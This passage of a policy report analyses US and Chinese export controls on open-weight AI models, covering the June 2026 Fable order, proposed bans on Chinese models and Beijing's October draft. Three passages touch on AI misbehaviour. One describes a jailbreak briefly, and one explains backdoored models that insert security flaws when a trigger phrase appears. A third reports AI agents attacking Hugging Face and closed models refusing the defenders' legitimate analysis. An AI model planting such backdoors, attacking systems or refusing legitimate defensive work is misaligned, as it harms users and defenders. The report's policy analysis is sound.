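- They thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models themselves.

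The second reason is much weaker than it was in January 2025, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best public model when Moonshot released it. The first reason probably still holds, but mainly because developers have learned to train strong models with less compute.

The officials' case for controlling closed weights also applies to open ones. They warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that copies would be hard to stop. Publishing the weights would also make them available to such a group. The exemption for open models therefore depended on their staying weaker than closed ones, and officials promised to keep monitoring them.

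### A threshold that rose with the best open model

BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than models anyone could download, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. Suppose a company published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and officials judged that matching it took about that much compute. Closed models trained with less than that would then need no licence, so the effective threshold would triple. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could raise the threshold this way.

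The formula worked less well if an open developer was unusually efficient. Moonshot probably pretrained Kimi K3 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If officials had taken that figure as the compute needed to match K3, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. An American company that had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a worse model would still have needed a licence to send it abroad.

A company could also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS exempted the result if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (National Law Review gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.) Even 2 × 10^25 operations is about twice what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro.

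Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091, because the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, though the entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Officials used a different power when they wanted to restrict two American models in June 2026.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

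The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

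Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Officials often use such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to every foreign national.

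The Harvard essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that having a chance to obtain technology was not the same as receiving it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though programmers can work backwards from it to the source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

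Commerce soon let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls entirely, and access returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic agreed to give officials its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

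The legal doubts about the order were mostly about controlling access. Weights are a much easier case, because a company that sends the file abroad has plainly exported something. Export law therefore applies most clearly to weights that a developer keeps private, but it stops applying once the developer publishes them.

### What foreigners could download that month

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that Z.ai advertised it as AI without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk.

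Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the order. The order could have affected only the advertising and perhaps the dates, because Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in hacking, so it couldn't fully replace the models that Anthropic had switched off. A hacker who lost access to Fable 5 lost some ability, at least if the jailbreak worked as well as officials feared. But the hacker could download GLM-5.2, remove its safeguards and use it with no company watching. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, also stayed on sale.

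Foreign businesses had more reason to change suppliers because Washington had shown that it could cut off an American service overnight. It couldn't switch off a model they had already downloaded. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". They also cite the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before the order, so it is weak evidence of lost trust.

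### What controlling publication would take

If officials wanted to stop an American company from publishing a strong model, they would first have to change the "published" rule. BIS wrote the rule, can amend it, and has already made exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under export controls until its publisher notifies the government, and since 2020 the controls have also covered certain files for 3D-printing guns when they are posted online.

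The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials setting new controls on emerging technology to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean (2025) discusses these factors in *AI Export Controls* and argues that many controls on AI software would fail this test, though she thinks officials should keep reviewing the question. The rules also let BIS drop a control when comparable foreign products are available.

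Which models a control should cover depends partly on what foreign users can already download and whether the developer plans to publish. A ban on publishing Amazon's Ergo would have achieved little, since a better Chinese model was free to download. Fable 5.2 would have given foreign users much more, but Anthropic had no plans to publish it.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably miss every well-known open model released so far, so it would be a poor way to identify the models that matter. Officials would do better to cover American models that clearly beat the best foreign open-weight model. They would have to test each candidate before release and update the comparison whenever a Chinese developer published a new model. Under 4E091, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Energy Department would have made a similar comparison.

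The definition would also need to cover modified versions. Otherwise a company could publish a weaker model and release the improvements separately.

Export controls on open-weight models also lack political support. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signalled that the administration opposed them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

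### Free speech and the encryption cases

An export control on publishing weights would restrict Americans as well as foreigners, because a public website can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic couldn't do so even for a service with customer accounts. A company that needed a licence to let foreigners download a model would in practice need one to publish it at all. That raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech.

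American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required export licences for strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the text that programmers write and read. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It found that the system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review.

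That ruling isn't binding, because the full appeals court withdrew it to hear the case again. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. In April 2000 an appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, so the court gave the government more room to regulate it than it would a political pamphlet. Officials would still have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it.

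The government did better in an earlier case. In 1996 a trial judge let it refuse Philip Karn permission to export a disk of encryption code, although anyone could export a printed book containing the same code.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody writes them line by line or can read hundreds of billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and they can't fully share some results any other way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Bernstein's case suggests these might be clear standards, a short deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge, none of which the secret letter of June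 2026 included.

If courts applied the reasoning in Junger's case to weights, the government would struggle to show that blocking an American model reduced a danger when an equally good Chinese one was free to download. It would have a better case for blocking a model with a new ability to help make biological weapons.

Sanctions law wouldn't avoid the problem. It lets the president restrict a wider range of dealings with foreigners, but the Harvard essay points out that Congress has barred its use against informational materials. Published weights might well count as informational materials.

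### Joe Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint has to be somewhere that a person or company subject to American law still holds something a foreign user needs.

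Export law can restrict a developer until it publishes a model's weights. After that, the best candidates for regulation are the companies that supply computing power. The November 2026 chip rule already works through these suppliers, and an American cloud company can refuse to run an open model for foreign customers. Neither control stops someone who already has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model.

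Export controls may also apply to a model's answers. The Just Security article on outputs comes from Khawam's institute, which tested models from four leading American developers. Each produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence under weapons export rules. The institute did not build anything to check that the information was correct. The article argues that such answers can be exports even when the model is open to the public, because an answer to one person hasn't been published.

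The article identifies the exporter of a closed model's answers as the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. It does not cover open-weight models, but applying the same test to them shows a limit on the law's reach. An American company that hosts an open model and sends a missile design to a customer in Iran may be the exporter. But if an engineer in Tehran runs the model on a local server, nobody in the United States sends the design, so the test finds no American exporter.

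### The case that controls would leak and cost too much

A Just Security article published soon after DeepSeek-R1 appeared calls export controls on open models "porous and ineffective". Developers would have to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access. A rival state could still steal the weights or get them through an intermediary, and the controls wouldn't stop misuse by people inside the United States.

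Earlier controls on software give some support to this view. *From PGP to Mythos*, a history of failed export controls, describes how governments agreed in the early 2010s to require spyware companies to get licences to sell abroad. Those companies at least had customers whom officials could investigate, whereas a developer that posts a model online usually does not know who downloads it.

Controls on publication are imperfect if thieves can steal some private weights, but weights that a few spies hold are still much less widely available than weights on Hugging Face. The existence of foreign substitutes is a much stronger objection than theft, and it applies to nearly every open model that an American company has released.

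Graylin and Rosenwasser are more concerned with the harm to the United States. They think controls on models lead other governments to see American AI as unreliable and push them towards Chinese models. They would keep American models open to the world while regulating AI at home. Their evidence comes mainly from an order against hosted models. A control on future publication would damage trust less, because users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but it would leave developers abroad with fewer new American models to build on.

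The Just Security article proposes reviewing the risks of each model instead of screening each user. Most models would stay open, but one that could help design a biological weapon might go only to approved researchers. This would protect against domestic as well as foreign misuse without sorting users by nationality. But a rule that let officials forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model would still raise the free-speech question, whether or not it was called an export control.

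## Proposals in Washington and Beijing to restrict Chinese open models

American export law can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model in China, so American officials and legislators who worry about Chinese models have mostly proposed limits on the Americans who use them. The Chinese government can stop a developer from releasing the weights, and in October 2026 it proposed rules that could be used to do so.

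### American proposals since January 2025

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest ban days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of Chinese models and exports of American ones to China, including open-weight models, according to Just Security. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

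Limits on government use have gone further. By mid-2025, some federal agencies and several states had barred DeepSeek from government devices. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported that two Republicans and two Democrats then introduced a bill to keep all AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries out of the federal government. A council that handles security risks in government purchasing would decide which systems to exclude, and agencies could still use excluded systems for research and counterterrorism. Nobody knew how much Chinese AI the agencies were using.

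The Trump administration also considered four other measures in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
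- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. One source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. (Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.)

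The Reuters report *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) gives a different reason for the Entity List delay, the administration's fear of worsening relations with Beijing. According to the report, a committee of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. If that fear was the main reason, a quarrel with China could revive the listings quickly, since the committee has already approved them.

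A dispute seemed to have begun in July 2026 over the claim that Moonshot had distilled American models for Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought some Chinese technology companies seemed certain to be added to the Entity List. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that K3 had packed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

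Since then, Washington has mainly targeted how Chinese laboratories get chips and training data. American agencies published a warning about distillation in September, and the Commerce Department restricted the rental of chips abroad in November. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, and the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI that month. The administration may have had the same diplomatic reason for caution as in June.

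In early December 2026, American companies could still legally download, host and build on Chinese open-weight models. A month earlier, Meyers, Sharma and Tridgell (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether the government could implement one.

### What each measure would do

An Entity List designation would affect users less than is commonly assumed. The licence requirement covers what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face sends DeepSeek nothing. One of Axios' sources said a listing would effectively cut off American access, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, and in 2026 the department's CAISI downloaded and tested the company's GLM-5.2 model.

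A listing could still hurt a company that works closely with the developer. An American hosting firm might need a licence to share technical details with Moonshot that help K3 run faster. Cautious companies might also drop a listed developer's models even though the law still allowed their use.

Treasury sanctions could go further by barring Americans from paying or dealing with a named company. Someone running K3 on a private server pays Moonshot nothing, so little would change for that user. But if sanctions barred negotiations with Moonshot, large hosting companies couldn't get the permission that K3's licence requires. The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 requires no contact with its developer, so sanctions on Z.ai would affect hosts much less. The legal protection for informational materials might also limit such sanctions.

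The supply-chain rules probably relied on the power Commerce used in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky had to stop selling to Americans and sending them updates, but customers could legally keep using the copies they had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, while a downloaded AI model keeps all its abilities and only falls behind newer ones. A similar rule would therefore protect Americans less from a model they already had.

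The 2025 drafts never became public, so the table gives only their likely effects.

| Measure | Someone who already has the file | A cloud host | A company that has built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Keeps a working copy | Can't bring in new Chinese models | Can't legally get the next version |
| Ban on government use | No effect | Must offer agencies another model | Changes the model or loses government customers |
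| Security advisory | No legal effect | May lose cautious customers | Has to answer customers' doubts |
| Hosting order | No effect | Pays if the model causes a breach | Pays more for hosting or runs its own servers |
| Supply-chain rule | Can probably keep using it | May have to stop selling access | May have to replace the model |
| Entity List | No effect | May need a licence to send the developer technology | May need a licence to send the developer technology |
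| Treasury sanctions | Little effect | Can't pay the developer or negotiate a licence | Can't buy support from the developer |

No host can prove that a model contains no hidden flaws, so the hosting order would probably have led many hosts to stop offering Chinese models. Some of their customers might then have run the same models on their own machines, where no host would be checking for misuse.

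### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction worry about hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to write sound code unless a request contains a particular phrase, in which case it adds a security flaw. Nobody could find the phrase by reading the model's hundreds of billions of weights. Running the model on private servers wouldn't help, because the flaw would be in the code the model wrote.

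Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model gave a harmful answer to one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A company sending a million requests a day would get about one harmful answer daily. A deliberately planted trigger could be even harder to find, because ordinary requests might never contain it.

The risk of backdoors is a good reason to keep untested models away from power grids and weapons systems. But Axios' sources spoke of "potential" backdoors and didn't describe one that anyone had found. Companies can also check the code a model writes, as they should with code from any source.

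Political bias in Chinese models is easier to establish. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in Tech Policy Press that developers build some political discipline into the weights themselves. This bias matters a lot to a publisher of history textbooks but very little to a company using the model to sort invoices.

Another worry is dependence on Chinese suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes a speaker at a June 2026 CNAS panel who said that wide adoption of Chinese AI in poorer countries could lead to a "Huawei model on steroids". These countries would rely on Chinese equipment that didn't work with American systems. But limiting what American companies use would not reduce this dependence, because a ministry in Kenya, for example, would still need a better offer from another supplier.

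American use of Chinese models may also help China's AI industry. CNAS argued in August that the spread of these models among American firms was displacing American open-source developers. Barring American companies from using them would take those companies out of the feedback loop that USCC describes, and some would move to American open models. Chinese developers would still have users in other countries, and they would lose little income from people who download their models for free.

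American companies would lose less ability by giving up Chinese models now than they would have in July, when Axios called strong American alternatives limited at best. On 3 December Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 84 days of progress behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about what a company would lose by switching. The company would also have to test the new model and redo any fine-tuning, which could be a bigger burden for a small firm than the loss in ability.

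### Hugging Face's investigation

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example of what defenders might lose. Hugging Face's security staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. To analyse it, they had to show a model real attack commands and malicious code. The closed models refused because their developers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

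The staff turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own hardware. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by Uren, agents running on the model reconstructed the order of events, identified which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

Rosenquist's *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* says Hugging Face's team had no option except a Chinese model. That is probably too strong, because the team could also have tried American open models such as GPT-OSS, though they might have done the work less well. GLM-5.2 is good at hacking, and that skill also helps in understanding an attack. Hugging Face earns money from hosting open models, so it has a reason to publicise the story.

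Closed developers could fix part of this problem by giving companies under attack access to their advanced models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for selected security firms that look for flaws. But a company under attack needs a model that day and may not have signed up in advance. Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models doesn't make sense.

A ban with an exception for research or security would allow an investigation like Hugging Face's if staff could use the exception without waiting for approval. A ban on hosting would not have affected the investigation, because Hugging Face ran the model itself. The incident is therefore a strong argument against a ban like Hawley's but a weak one against limits on government use.

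Restrictions would also hurt small companies. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies asked the administration to preserve access to open models. They cited a survey of founders in which nearly half used open-weight models in their products. The figure covers open models from every country, so it doesn't show how many startups rely on Chinese ones.

### Deciding which models are Chinese

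Any restriction also needs a definition of a Chinese model. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer who opposes a ban, asks how one would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, a model that an American company runs on local servers, or a modified version hosted in Europe. He is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but his questions are fair.

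Cursor's coding models show how hard it is to define a Chinese model. Suppose a rule counted a model as Chinese if at least a fifth of its training compute came from a Chinese developer. Composer 2, at about 25%, would count as Chinese and Composer 2.5, at 15%, would count as American, although Cursor built both on the same Kimi weights. A hidden flaw in those weights could have survived the extra training in either model.

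A rule based on ancestry would cover both, along with every other model that descends from Chinese weights. But it would give odd results for some other models. For example, DeepSeek made one of its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, so the weights are mostly American but a Chinese company changed them last. Officials should probably count that model as Chinese if they are worried about hidden flaws, but not if they are worried about dependence on Chinese pretraining.

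Enforcement would then depend on companies declaring where their models came from, which Cursor at first failed to do for Composer 2. A firm could try to hide a model's origin by renaming its files, training it further and selling only its answers. Officials could probably detect some cases by comparing weights or answers, but they would need to inspect private servers to check thoroughly.

As Amodei and others have pointed out, criminals would ignore US restrictions on Chinese open models. They also have the strongest published weights already, so the restrictions would mainly affect law-abiding businesses. This objection is strong if the aim is to stop attacks, but weaker if the aim is to keep hidden flaws out of American companies' software or to reduce their support for Chinese industry, because both depend on what law-abiding businesses do.

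Schnapper-Casteras proposes that the government use existing laws against account fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict chips, and decline to buy particular AI products. Purchasing restrictions are probably the easiest of these to enforce, because an agency can require a supplier to identify its models and cancel the contract if the supplier lies. One of Axios' sources also expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure to have more effect than an outright ban.

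### Openness and control in Beijing

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe the Chinese government's support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power that also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models.

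Beijing began to reconsider as the models grew more capable. On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the models. The talks showed growing concern about the models' hacking ability, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The state planning agency and the Commerce Ministry both took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but officials had not yet decided on any of them.

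At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with those who took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI safe.

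Webster thinks the speech shows that Beijing hadn't yet settled how to balance the two aims. He reasons that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it must have found the risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind. People in China go online under several layers of identity checks, and running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, so the police could probably trace anyone who used one to organise a revolt.

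Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on China itself is more likely to do so. When he published his analysis on 17 August, American and British testers had found K3 well behind the best closed models in hacking. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released that month, came much closer. If Webster is right, pressure for control should have grown after that. The Commerce Ministry's explanation for its October proposal is consistent with this, since it cited AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

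Cheung and Wang had expected a tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Such a system would need reliable tests for dangerous abilities. Without them, CNAS warns, officials will misjudge some models, and a dangerous one that passed would spread around the world.

### Whether the October list covers weights

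On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or central government work. Developers were unlikely to publish those anyway, so the restricted technologies, which companies can still export if they follow the rules, matter more for open models.

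The draft seems to cover some new weights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it applies to "overseas deployment" of models that contain restricted technology but exempts foreign use through websites, apps and other online services. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which would be unnecessary if open releases were wholly exempt.

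*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration mattered for future transfers.

Suppose Alibaba finishes a new Qwen model that contains restricted technology. Under the draft, it could sell a German bank the model's answers over the internet without permission. Installing the model on the bank's own servers would count as exporting technology and come under the controls. To publish the weights on Hugging Face, Alibaba would probably use the simplified procedure. The bank could keep using any older Qwen model it had downloaded, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

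That exemption resembles the American rule on published items. But if the Chinese system works as the registrations suggest, a developer has to deal with the government before it publishes a model. Beijing would therefore have a check before release, the last point at which it can stop a model from spreading. Washington gave up that check when it exempted open models.

The draft leaves much undecided. The ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and small Qwen models may be among them. How strict the system is will depend on how often officials refuse or delay a release. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the proposal didn't immediately stop China's strongest open releases.

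Washington's November rule may make Chinese developers want to publish more models. They now have fewer rented chips abroad to serve foreign customers, who can run published models on their own chips. Chinese companies could therefore press Beijing to approve releases, even as the models' hacking abilities give it more reason to refuse.

### Countries that rely on Chinese weights

Many governments have treated open weights as a way to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier, a goal often called AI sovereignty. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the October draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models, with consequences for that goal. Stanford's research institute HAI had warned in December 2025 that the Chinese government's support for open models was not guaranteed to last.

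If Beijing stopped new releases, a country that had already downloaded Qwen or Kimi could keep using its copies, and nobody could switch them off. But those copies would fall behind the frontier. At its pace between April and November 2026 on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would advance in a year by nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A city that uses a model to answer questions about rubbish collection could keep the same one for years, but a national cybersecurity centre that did so would soon have worse tools than its attackers.

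The country could also pay to use new Chinese models over the internet, which the draft would allow. But its data would then go to the Chinese company, which could close the account. Open weights had seemed to solve that problem. Closed American models have the same drawback, as Washington's order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. On the CNAS panel that month, Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result. A Chinese clampdown would remove part of those models' appeal.

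Switching to another open model would be easier for governments that had prepared. They could move to Amazon's Ergo and lose the same 84 days or so of progress as an American company. A language model built on Qwen, such as Rio de Janeiro's, would need retraining on a new base, which Sharma thinks a ministry could do within months. Retraining requires the original training data and staff who know how to use it, but some governments bought their systems from contractors and may have neither.

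K2-Horizon, the open-source model from Abu Dhabi, offers a different kind of protection because its data and code are published. A group of countries with enough chips could in principle use them to train a successor, which they couldn't do with Kimi or Qwen.

Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advises users to stop assuming that every future release will be available. Chinese restrictions would also change the debate in Washington. Once the Chinese models already published became outdated, the availability of Chinese substitutes would be a much weaker argument against limiting American releases, and American companies could win more foreign users by publishing their own models.
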